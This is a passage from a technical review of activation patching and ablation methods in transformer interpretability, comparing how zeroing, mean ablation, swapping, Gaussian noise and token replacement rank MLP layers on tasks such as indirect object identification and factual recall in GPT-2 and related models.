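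Wang and colleagues found that ablating this one layer makes the model rank the wrong name above the correct one on IOI. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports similar damage on three tasks in which GPT-2 small continues a sequence such as "1 2 3". Of the 12 MLP layers, layers 0 and 9 were highly important, probably for different reasons. With numerals, the model's intermediate prediction was the last number in the prompt at some point between layers 6 and 8, and the next number in the sequence from layer 9 onwards. Layer 9 therefore seems to do something specific to the task, while the paper suggests that layer 0 acts as a "further embedding". Ablation scores are high for both layers and don't distinguish these roles.

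Zhang and Nanda set the first MLP layer aside. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they attributed the large effects in the first few layers to the first MLP layer, which they said influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. Setting it aside makes sense when looking for task-specific components, but it doesn't settle whether the layer's output at a particular position matters more for some tasks than others.

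### Swapping against zeroing

Guo and colleagues compared two ways of replacing a layer's output on three tasks: IOI, factual recall and induction. In factual recall, the model completes a statement from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. In induction, it continues a sequence that has already appeared once in the prompt. For each task, they made 500 pairs of a source prompt and a donor prompt. They then replaced one layer's output on the source prompt, at the final token only, with either zeros or the same layer's output at the final token of the donor prompt. They call the second replacement a swap, and it is a form of resample ablation.

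With Y as the logit difference, their two indices are

S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / 2Var(Y)

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / 2Var(Y)

The denominator is the expected squared difference between the scores of two unrelated prompts, so an index of 1 means that changing one layer's output moves the score as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would. Guo and colleagues adapted the indices from Sobol sensitivity analysis, which divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs.

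The difference between the indices, δ = S_swap − S_zero, is positive when a wrong output does more damage than no output. The paper then calls the layer a content channel, meaning that it carries information the task needs. When δ is negative, the paper calls the layer a substrate, meaning that the rest of the computation needs the layer to output something but depends less on what it outputs.

On factual recall, the first MLP layer's swap index was 0.181 and δ was 0.103, so its zero index was about 0.078. The swap index was 2.31 times the zero index. Swapping typically moved the logit difference by about 0.6 of its standard deviation across prompts, and zeroing moved it by about 0.4.

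In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completes the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP layer's output at "by" with its output at the end of "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from the model's top prediction to its 95th.

### Two rankings by zero ablation

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues write that the first MLP layer ranks first under mean ablation, "matching the swap and zero rankings", but in the main text they rank it 9th under zero ablation. The two statements almost certainly refer to different scores.

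The paper defines a zero-ablation ranking only in a later pruning experiment, which orders layers by the average drop in the logit difference. The first attention layer and MLP layer 8 rank highest on that score, which is consistent with the first MLP layer ranking 9th. The appendix instead compares squared changes, and the paper's other figures imply that the first MLP layer ranks first under zero ablation on that measure. The second-highest swap index is at most a third of the first MLP layer's, or about 0.06, and no layer's zero index exceeds its swap index by more than 0.007. Every other layer's zero index is therefore below 0.07, compared with 0.078 for the first MLP layer.

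A layer can rank first on squared changes and 9th on the average drop if zeroing it raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others. The changes then cancel in the average but not in the squares. This makes the contrast between 9th and 1st place less informative than it looks, because most of it comes from the change of score. When Guo and colleagues used squared changes throughout, zero, mean and swap ablation all put the layer first. The replacement value still affects how large the damage is:

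| Replacement for the first MLP layer's output at the final token (factual recall) | Index |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.078 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0.103 |
| Output on a matched factual prompt | 0.181 |
| Output on an IOI prompt | 0.196 |
| Output on a random factual prompt | 0.202 |

Zeroing did the least damage. Mean ablation did more, which is why the gap between swapping and mean ablation (0.067) is smaller than the gap between swapping and zeroing (0.092). Guo and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gap to mean ablation being the gentler method.

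This conflicts with the linear calculation in the previous section, where mean ablation can't do more damage than zeroing, and swapping can do at most twice as much damage as zeroing. The ratio of 2.31 is only slightly over that limit and could be noise, since the 95% interval for the swap index runs from 0.13 to 0.24. The conflict still matters for interpreting δ. Guo and colleagues prove that its sign shows whether the varying part of a layer's output outweighs the constant part, but the proof assumes that the rest of the model responds almost linearly. They acknowledge that the size of the error from this assumption can't be observed in a real model.

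### What the swapped output carries

Guo and colleagues used CounterFact's labels for each fact's subject (such as Yahoo! Tech) and relation (such as being owned by something) to build sets of 141 source-donor pairs and find out what information the swap was changing. The first MLP layer's swap index was 0.214 when source and donor differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they had the same subject, and 0.081 when they had the same relation. By contrast, the index for attention layer 9 fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same and barely changed when the relation was the same.

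To interpret these figures, they model a layer's output as the sum of a relation part, a subject part and a remainder. If the parts are independent, the relation accounts for 0.214 − 0.081 = 0.133 of the index (about three fifths), the subject for 0.214 − 0.172 = 0.042, and the remainder for the other 0.039.

One of their arguments for this result doesn't work for the first MLP layer. Same-subject pairs were matched more loosely than same-relation pairs, with a median gap in logit difference 1.63 times as large, and they conclude that their estimate of the relation effect is conservative. This is true for attention layer 9, where same-subject swaps did less damage despite the looser match. For the first MLP layer, the looser match could have made same-subject swaps more damaging. The bias is probably small, because the choice of donor made little difference. They normally drew each donor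 from the source's ten nearest neighbours, measured by the logit difference and by the size of each layer's direct contribution to the logits. Donors ranging from the single nearest neighbour to a random prompt gave indices between 0.124 and 0.189, with no clear trend.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the layer carries a "relation frame". The extended-embedding account suggests a simpler explanation, that the layer mostly carries the identity of the last word. In the Yahoo example, the source prompt ends in "by" and the donor in "in", so the swap gives later layers the effective embedding of "in" where the prompt has "by". Prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, so using a donor with the same relation would reduce the damage even if the layer carried nothing else about the relation. Because the subject and relation labels can't separate these explanations, a test could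 use donors that share the source's last word but not its relation.

The last-word explanation also fits the other two tasks:

- IOI prompts typically end in "to", so a swap between two of them changes the first MLP layer's output very little. Guo and colleagues found that it left the answer largely intact, and that δ was −0.122.
- In induction, the model has to look up where the last token occurred before, so a swap should send it to the wrong place. In their example, the correct word, "refining", fell from 1st to 3,408th, and words from the donor prompt entered the top five.

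They exclude the induction result because the index exceeded 1, which they treat as a sign that the swap pushed the model off-distribution. But the index can also exceed 1 because its denominator measures how much the score varies between prompts. If the model scores well on every prompt, this variance is small, and any change that breaks the task produces a very large index. For example, if the logit difference has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a swap reduces it to 0 on every prompt, the index is about 50.

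The effect on factual recall also varied widely between relations. The index was 0.93 for prompts about ownership, like the Yahoo example, which is the highest figure Guo and colleagues give for any relation. It was above 0.10 for only 11 of the 22 relations they analysed separately.

### How the swap affects the prediction

To separate the first MLP layer's direct effect from its effect through later layers, Guo and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the late attention and MLP layers at the outputs they had on the unmodified prompt. They call this clamping, and measured

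recovered fraction = 1 − E[(Y − Y_clamp)²] / E[(Y − Y_swap)²]

Clamping recovered 0.82 of the squared change (95% interval 0.77 to 0.86). It would have recovered nothing if the swapped output affected only the direct path. Late MLP layers alone accounted for 0.57 and late attention layers for 0.17, while the remaining 0.08 could be attributed to either.

This helps explain why the layer ranked 11th by direct logit attribution, which multiplies a layer's output by the unembedding matrix and leaves out its effects through later layers. Such a method will underrate a layer that mainly supplies input to other layers. The layer ranked 13th by AtP*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching without running each patch. Gradients account for effects through later layers, but only through a local approximation, which can be poor for a change as large as replacing one word's representation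 with another's.

### Keeping only the top-ranked layers

Guo and colleagues also tested their ranking by keeping a few layers and zeroing the rest at the final token. They measured accuracy as how often the model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, which was 91.2% for the full model. Keeping only the first MLP layer and attention layer 9, the top two layers by swapping, gave 70.0% accuracy and preserved 78.5% of the logit difference. Keeping the top two by average drop under zero ablation gave 57.4% accuracy and preserved 26.4% of the logit difference. Random pairs averaged 59.5% accuracy.

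The swap ranking's accuracy advantage disappeared with larger sets. With four layers kept, the zero-ablation ranking was slightly more accurate (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two were equally accurate. The swap ranking still preserved more of the logit difference in both cases.

The paper claims from these results that pruning could remove 43.6% of the model's parameters and keep the accuracy of the eight-layer version. This doesn't follow from the experiment, which zeroed the layers only at the final token. Deleting a layer would remove it at every position, including those of the words that name the subject.

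### How far the result generalises

The restriction to the final token also explains much of the apparent conflict with earlier work. Wang and colleagues ablated the whole first MLP layer, which affects the representation of every word in the prompt, while Guo and colleagues changed only the representation of the last word, which in factual recall is often a preposition. Guo and colleagues' ranking therefore doesn't measure how much the layer matters at the subject's tokens, where other research on factual recall has found important MLP layers. They also tested only single-token answers.

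Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model with about 12 times as many parameters, only partly match those for GPT-2 small. Its first MLP layer was among the top three of 56 layers on factual recall and had a swap-to-zero ratio of 5.37, far above the linear limit of 2 and the highest of any layer in either model. But its first attention layer ranked first, with a strongly negative δ, so zeroing that layer did more damage than swapping it. Guo and colleagues present this as the same early-layer pattern with a different type of layer ranked first. But by their definition, a layer with a negative δ is a substrate and not a content channel, so only the result for Qwen's first MLP layer supports their account of GPT-2 small.

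## Choosing the corrupted input and the direction of patching

In Guo and colleagues' factual-recall experiments, swapping the first MLP layer's output did less than half as much damage when the donor and source prompts had the same relation as when their relations differed. The layer had the same role in the model in both cases, but the difference between its outputs on the two prompts changed, and patching measures only that difference.

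### Only differences show up

If an MLP layer has the same output on both prompts at some position, patching it there gives a score of exactly zero, however much the model relies on that layer.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several partner prompts for studying how a model locates the Colosseum, and the choice affects which MLP layers appear important. One pair, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", changes the landmark. Another pair keeps the Colosseum but changes the requested attribute, with one prompt ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of". The prompts in this second pair are identical until "city" or "country", and attention cannot use later tokens, so every MLP layer has the same output at "Colosseum" on both prompts and scores zero there. If some of these layers retrieve facts about the Colosseum that the model needs for both prompts, only the Louvre pair,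 of the two, can reveal them.

The usual remedy is to try several alterations. In indirect object identification (IOI), changing "John and Mary … John" to "John and Mary … Mary" changes which name is correct, while changing it to "John and Mary … Alice" removes the repetition that makes the task solvable. Zhang and Nanda compared two alterations in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the two earlier names with random ones, it detected all three (using the logit difference as the score). The model and the clean prompts were the same in both experiments, so the heads were equally important in both.

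Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the input for exploring what a component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, since a narrow change would leave parts of it untested.

### What a mean leaves in place

Mean ablation similarly removes only the information that varies across the reference distribution. Wang and colleagues ran into this with IOI, where every prompt repeats a name. A layer's average output over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, so replacing its output with that average would make the layer's detection of the repetition seem unimportant.

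They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts follow the same templates but have no single right answer. The researchers also averaged within each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. This keeps grammatical information in the average and removes information about which names occur and whether one is repeated.

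Li and Janson cite earlier work that averaged over the training distribution, which for a language model is mostly general web text. Such an average removes more:

| Information in the layer's output | Mean over IOI prompts | Mean over three-name prompts | Mean over web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name is correct | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| That one name occurs twice | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| That a name should come next | Kept | Kept | Lost |
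| What the layer outputs on all text | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The difference can be large under the squared error from the section on replacement values, (μ − a)² + σ² for a constant a. Suppose a layer always outputs 5 on IOI prompts but averages 0 on web text. Its measured importance on IOI prompts is 0 if we replace its output with the IOI mean, and 25 if we use the web-text mean.

Either figure can be right, depending on the question. Someone studying how the model chooses between Mary and John should keep the part of the layer's output that is common to all such sentences. Someone studying how much the model relies on the layer when it reads these sentences should remove that part too. The score also matters, because removing a constant that raises all names' logits equally changes the KL divergence but not the logit difference.

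The choice between the two narrower reference sets may matter little for single components. Li and Janson got very similar results on GPT-2 small with averages over IOI prompts and averages over prompts with altered names. Most of the components they compared were attention heads, though, so they could easily have missed a difference confined to one or two MLP layers.

### Noise and token replacement

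Activation patching needs a corrupted run, which researchers commonly produce in one of two ways. Gaussian noising adds normally distributed noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as the words that name the subject of a fact. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for related ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The method is called symmetric because either prompt can serve as the clean one.

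Noise is easier to use because it works on any prompt and doesn't need a paired one. But it produces embeddings that don't belong to any token, which the model never received in training. The noise is also added to the original embedding, so even at three standard deviations the result has a correlation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can still recover the right answer, so patching has nothing to restore.

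Replacement avoids both problems, but it gives the corrupted prompt an answer of its own. The corrupted run therefore favours "Rome", whereas a noised run may favour no particular answer.

### The claim that facts sit in middle MLP layers

The best-known patching result about MLP layers used noise to corrupt the input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject's embeddings cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then reran the noised prompt with selected activations restored to their clean values and measured how much of the probability came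 back.

Restoring ten consecutive MLP layers at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, about a third of what the noise had removed. Restoring attention layers there raised it by 1.6 points. The MLP effect was largest for windows centred near layer 17. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

They also tested whether the information had to pass through the MLP layers. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token after one layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at an early layer then had almost no effect, while restoring it at a later layer worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this loss at early layers. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output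 stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the form of the noise by trying uniform noise, noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise on both the subject and the token after it. The effects were generally weaker but followed the same pattern. Noise of one standard deviation damaged the predictions too little to be useful. All these variants still used artificial embeddings, so the checks didn't show what would happen with a real but different subject.

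### The same test with real subjects

Zhang and Nanda ran that test on GPT-2 XL. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts of matching length from Meng and colleagues' datasets. One pair was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They corrupted each prompt once with noise and once by replacing its subject with its partner's, then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token.

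With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original study. With token replacement, no peak stood out. Across windows of different sizes, the noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high as the replacement peak, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. The same disparity appeared in GPT-2 large.

The change of baseline does not fully explain this gap. Suppose that components contribute additively to the logit difference between the two answers. Since Zhang and Nanda used every pair in both orders, a component that adds d on average to the clean logit difference subtracts d from the corrupted one. Under replacement, restoring it therefore moves the logit difference by 2d, out of a total of 2D between the corrupted and clean runs, where D is the clean logit difference. If noise merely made the logits of the two answers equal, restoring the component would move the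 logit difference by d out of a total of D. The normalised effect is d/D in both cases, so a ratio of 2 to 5 must come from interactions between components, or from noise doing something other than removing the subject.

Interference is one possible explanation. Under replacement, the restored MLP outputs represent the Eiffel Tower while the rest of the residual stream at that token still represents the Colosseum, and later layers may respond weakly to the mixture. Noise doesn't introduce a competing landmark. If interference is the cause, the noise result overstates how much the middle MLP layers could affect the output when a competing subject is present, but it could still be right about where the model processes the subject.

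Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks they found the opposite pattern. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prompts with two solved arithmetic problems followed by an unsolved one. They corrupted the two numbers in the last problem, either by adding noise or by replacing them with random numbers, and then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave an MLP peak up to 4 times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate the role of MLP layers, so it would be hard to correct an existing noise result by scaling it down.

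### Does noise push the model off-distribution?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that part of the discrepancy arises because noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small on IOI, where the attention heads that copy the right name to the output put an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name in ordinary prompts. When they replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, the heads behaved as usual but with the two names' roles swapped. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

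These weights alone are weak evidence of a malfunction, because the noised token is the one that shows which name occurs twice, and a model that had only lost this information might well divide its attention between the two names.

The copying heads depend on another group, the steering heads, which direct them away from the repeated name. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the steering heads' output in the corrupted run and measured the logit difference on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. It rose to 1.04 under replacement, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise. This suggests that noise did more than remove the information the steering heads supply, since restoring their output would otherwise have repaired most of the damage.

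Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and call for closer study of the hypothesis. The evidence also comes from attention heads on one task, so it doesn't establish that noise distorts MLP layers during factual recall. Such distortion is plausible, because the first MLP layer turns each token's embedding into the form that later layers read, and under noise its input corresponds to no token. They recommend replacement wherever possible and noise where no suitable partner prompt exists.

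### Factual recall with a fitted constant

Li and Janson also removed the subject by replacing its token embeddings with a constant vector, as in optimal ablation. For each component tested, they fitted the constant so that restoring that component recovered as much of the correct answer's probability as possible. They compared this method with Gaussian noise on GPT-2 XL, fitting on 60% of their prompts and testing on the rest.

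The fitted constant removed more information about the subject than noise did. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on the original prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The scores for MLP layers, restored five at a time, give the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovered:

| Where the MLP outputs were restored | Gaussian noise | Fitted constant |
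|---|---|---|
| All of the subject's tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Only the subject's last token | 19.3% | 11.1% |

When all the subject's tokens are included, the MLP layers matter about equally with noise and with the fitted constant. The last token accounts for more than half of the effect with noise, as Meng and colleagues' explanation predicts, but less than a third with the fitted constant. Li and Janson therefore conclude that the subject's earlier tokens may matter more than researchers had thought.

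Some of Meng and colleagues' own examples are consistent with this. The decisive activations were at "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters and at "Windows" for the developer of Windows Media Player. They presented these cases as exceptions to the usual pattern.

However, Li and Janson fitted the constant separately for each component, so two components' scores come from different corrupted inputs, each chosen to suit the component under test. A high score means that the component can restore the answer from a favourable corrupted input, which may not be the one used to test another component.

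### Tests on other and larger models

Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. More recent work covers larger models and other families, but still mostly corrupts the input with noise. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts for each and noise of three standard deviations. Restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had large effects in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in models that DeepSeek built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had large effects too.

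Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores facts mainly in early attention layers. Their next experiment doesn't fit that conclusion well. Starting from a run with restored activations, they set selected attention or MLP layers back to their corrupted values and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

| Model | MLP layers set back | Attention layers set back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
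| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on their MLP layers at least as much as GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues attribute the small attention figures to information taking other routes when one attention layer is blocked. They trust a different test more, in which they zeroed five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. They counted how many of the model's 50 top-scoring tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing early attention layers in Qwen reduced this count substantially.

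But zeroing is a poor way to settle this. Guo and colleagues found that zeroing the output of the first attention layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B did more damage than replacing it with the layer's output from another prompt. They tested the final token rather than the subject token, but the result suggests that some of the damage from zeroing comes from losing a constant part of the output rather than facts about the subject.

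Two other studies also find an early role for attention alongside the MLP layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports strong effects in GPT-J's earliest attention layers at the subject's last token. It attributes these to the model recognising names that span several tokens. Holding attention outputs at their corrupted values suggested that attention was not an important route for the fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLP layers. Qwen also had a secondary attention effect, as did Dream, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights. The 2026 paper and Choe and colleagues used the same strength of noise but disagree about which kind of layer matters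 more in Qwen.

Meng and colleagues suggested that early attention effects appear in smaller models because they have fewer layers in which to read a name. Choe and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind in GPT-2 small (12 layers) or GPT-2 medium (24 layers), so depth alone can't explain these effects.

Researchers have also used noise on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares the correct answer's logit with that of a wrong answer, for example "Virginia" with "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. The wrong answer affects only this score and does not appear in the input. The paper keeps only facts with a sufficient margin between the clean and noised runs, so its results are limited to facts that noise disrupts. This evidence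 does not show whether the MLP peak in larger models would remain if token replacement were used instead of noise.

### Noising and denoising

Most of the patches so far copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call patching in the opposite direction noising. The names refer to the direction of patching, not to Gaussian noise, so they also apply when the input is corrupted by token replacement. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on that output.

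These can give opposite answers. Suppose two MLP layers, A and B, output a = 1 and b = 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later MLP layer C combines them to produce the answer. If C needs both signals, it could compute

C = max(0, a + b − 1)

which is 1 only when a and b are both 1. This is an AND gate, and a single neuron can approximate it, because GeLU behaves much like max(0, ·). If either signal is enough, C could compute

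C = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

which is an OR gate built from two neurons. The table also includes a layer that simply averages the two signals:

| How C combines A and B | Answer restored by denoising A | Answer lost by noising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The results for B are the same by symmetry. In the AND case, denoising A leaves b at 0, so A appears useless although the model can't answer without it. In the OR case, noising A leaves b at 1, so A appears useless although it could support the answer alone. Patching C gives 1 in every case, so a researcher who only denoises an AND circuit, or only noises an OR circuit, finds C and misses the layers that feed it. When the contributions add up, both directions give the same result.

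Denoising can also attribute the effect of earlier components to a late MLP layer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

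Zero, mean and resample ablation all overwrite a layer in an otherwise ordinary run, so they resemble noising, whereas causal tracing is a form of denoising. If layers are redundant, ablating a middle MLP layer would do little damage and restoring the same layer would recover the answer, so studies that report these two results don't contradict each other. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work.

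In their study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 XL had negligible effects, so they restored ten together. Denoising a single layer could have a small effect because each layer contributes a small share of the answer, or because several layers have to work together. Noising the same layers one at a time could distinguish these explanations. It would cause equally small drops in performance if the layers contributed independently, but large drops if they depended on one another.

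## Choosing how many layers, positions and connections to patch

On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small could do without any one MLP layer after the first, but not without all eleven of them at once. Wang and colleagues measured these logit differences, using their three-name averages as replacement values:

| MLP layers ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.56 |
| Layer 0 | Negative, similar to the last row |
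| Any one of layers 1 to 11 | No large change |
| Layers 1 to 11 together | −1.1 |

A logit difference of −1.1 makes the repeated name about three times as probable as the right one. If the ablation had only removed the information about which name is right, the average difference should have been near 0, because the names in the prompts are random. The ablated model therefore still distinguishes the two names. Perhaps the heads that copy names still work, but nothing stops them from copying the name that occurs twice.

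Several explanations could reconcile the single and joint results. The joint ablation lowered the logit difference by 4.66, or 0.42 for each of the eleven layers. A drop of 0.42 would look minor beside the drop from ablating layer 0, so the layers may make small, separate contributions. They may instead be redundant, so that the model can lose any one of them but not all, or later layers may compensate when a single layer is missing. Fixing eleven terms of the residual stream at their averages may also disrupt the attention heads in ways that have little to do with names. Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLP layers to future work.

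Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, later found the same single-layer result in fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. They first trained the model on 6,360 IOI sentences, which raised its logit difference to 11.56 after three passes through the data. When they patched the MLP outputs one layer at a time, only layer 0 contributed significantly. They got the same result after fine-tuning the model on sentences with wrong endings, and after retraining that corrupted model on correct sentences.

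Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers' mechanisms don't change during fine-tuning, and they concentrate on the attention heads for this task. Their experiments don't support a conclusion that strong, because they never patched several MLP layers together. Eleven overlapping layers could all have changed without any single-layer patch showing it. On the greater-than task, where individual MLP layers do matter, they found clear changes. The scores that MLP layer 9 gives to endings above and below the start year differed by up to 40 in the original model and by up to 140 after fine-tuning.

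### Why the effects of two layers don't add up

Take the OR, AND and averaging circuits from the comparison of noising and denoising, in that order, and ablate both layers as well as each one alone. The cost of an ablation is the drop in the score, which is 1 for the intact model:

| How the layers share the work | Cost of ablating A | Cost of ablating B | Sum | Cost of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
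| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The damage from ablating both layers is 1 in every row, so a joint ablation can't show how much each layer contributes. Single ablations can't predict the joint damage either. They make two layers that duplicate each other look useless, and adding their effects counts the same damage twice when each layer depends on the other.

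The gap between the joint cost and the sum measures the interaction:

interaction = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

This is +1 in the first row, −1 in the second and 0 in the third.

Testing pairs may still not be enough. Suppose that each of eleven layers adds 0.2 to some signal, and a later component works normally as long as the total is at least 1. Ablating any six layers reduces the total from 2.2 to 1, and the model still does the task perfectly. Ablating any single layer or any of the 55 pairs would therefore have no effect on performance, yet ablating all eleven would stop the later component from working. One can test all 2,048 subsets of eleven layers on a small model, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional layer.

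Interactions also make the results depend on the order in which layers are tested. If either of two layers is enough, ablating the first has no effect. If that layer stays ablated, ablating the other has an effect of 1. García-Carrasco and colleagues permanently removed components from GPT-2 small, working from the last layer to the first, so the set of MLP layers that survived may partly reflect that order.

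One response is to average the effect of removing each layer over all orders of removal, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In the table, it is 0.5 for both layers in every row. The Shapley value divides the joint effect fairly, but it doesn't distinguish layers that duplicate each other from layers that depend on each other.

### Interactions in the greater-than task

The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small show both kinds of interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured them on the greater-than task by replacing each layer's output at each position with its average over prompts whose start year ended in "01", then recording the drop in the logit difference.

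Ablating MLP layer 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 24% more than the sum of the single effects, 0.891. The difference, +0.216, is the interaction between the two layers. Layer 2 also had a positive interaction with layer 3. The paper presents these interactions as evidence that layer 2's function overlaps with those of layers 1 and 3, so that each layer in a pair matters more when the other is ablated.

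Layer 0 had a negative interaction with each of layers 1, 2 and 3, as did layer 1 with layer 3. We should expect this in a chain. Ablating layer 0 removes part of the later layers' input, which already changes their outputs, so ablating them as well does less additional damage. For the same reason, the damage from ablating layer 0 alone includes some of the effect that later layers have through processing its output.

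These interactions are moderate, and layers 1 and 2 clearly matter even when ablated separately. The IOI result is more extreme, because ablating the layers one at a time made them seem unimportant enough to leave out of the explanation.

### Windows of adjacent layers

Many studies of factual recall patch a window of adjacent layers because patching a single layer can have a very small effect. Meng and colleagues used this method to find that the effect peaked in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL.

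Zhang and Nanda checked how much of such a peak comes from patching the layers together. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token one layer at a time, then added up the effects over each window. For example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6 to get a total for layer 4. With Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original study, they compared the highest value from each method among the middle layers:

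| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda conclude that windows tend to amplify weak localisation, and they suggest two explanations:

- **Less interference from corrupted layers.** If we restore only layer 16, layer 17 still computes its output from a largely corrupted stream, and that output may counteract what layer 16 supplied. Restoring both layers prevents this.
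- **Joint computation.** The layers may together perform a step that none can do alone, such as a large increase in the correct token's logit.

When effects are measured in probability, the joint effect of restoring several layers can also differ from the sum of their single effects even if the layers don't interact. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, restoring ten-layer windows raised the correct answer's average probability from 8.47% by up to 6.6 percentage points. If these averages came from a single prompt and each layer added the same amount to the correct token's logit, restoring one layer would raise the probability by about 0.52 points, and the ten single effects would add up to 5.2 points. The joint effect would be 1.27 times that sum because, when the probability is small, the softmax turns equal increases in the logit into increasingly large increases in probability.

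The softmax probably isn't the whole explanation. Its effect should grow with window size, but the measured ratio was highest for windows of five. Zhang and Nanda also report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the combinations they tested, which included the logit difference.

A window also blurs the location of an effect. If a single layer produced the whole effect, every ten-layer window containing it would score highly, and a broad region of layers would look important. In GPT-2 XL, each such window covers about a fifth of the layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small. They also recommend interpreting a window's result as the joint effect of its layers, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

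### Token positions and the choice of score

An experimenter who patches an MLP layer at one position has to decide which one, and the score can change the answer. Zhang and Nanda extended their factual-recall experiment to all token positions, using windows of five layers. They added up the effects over all the layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

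| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

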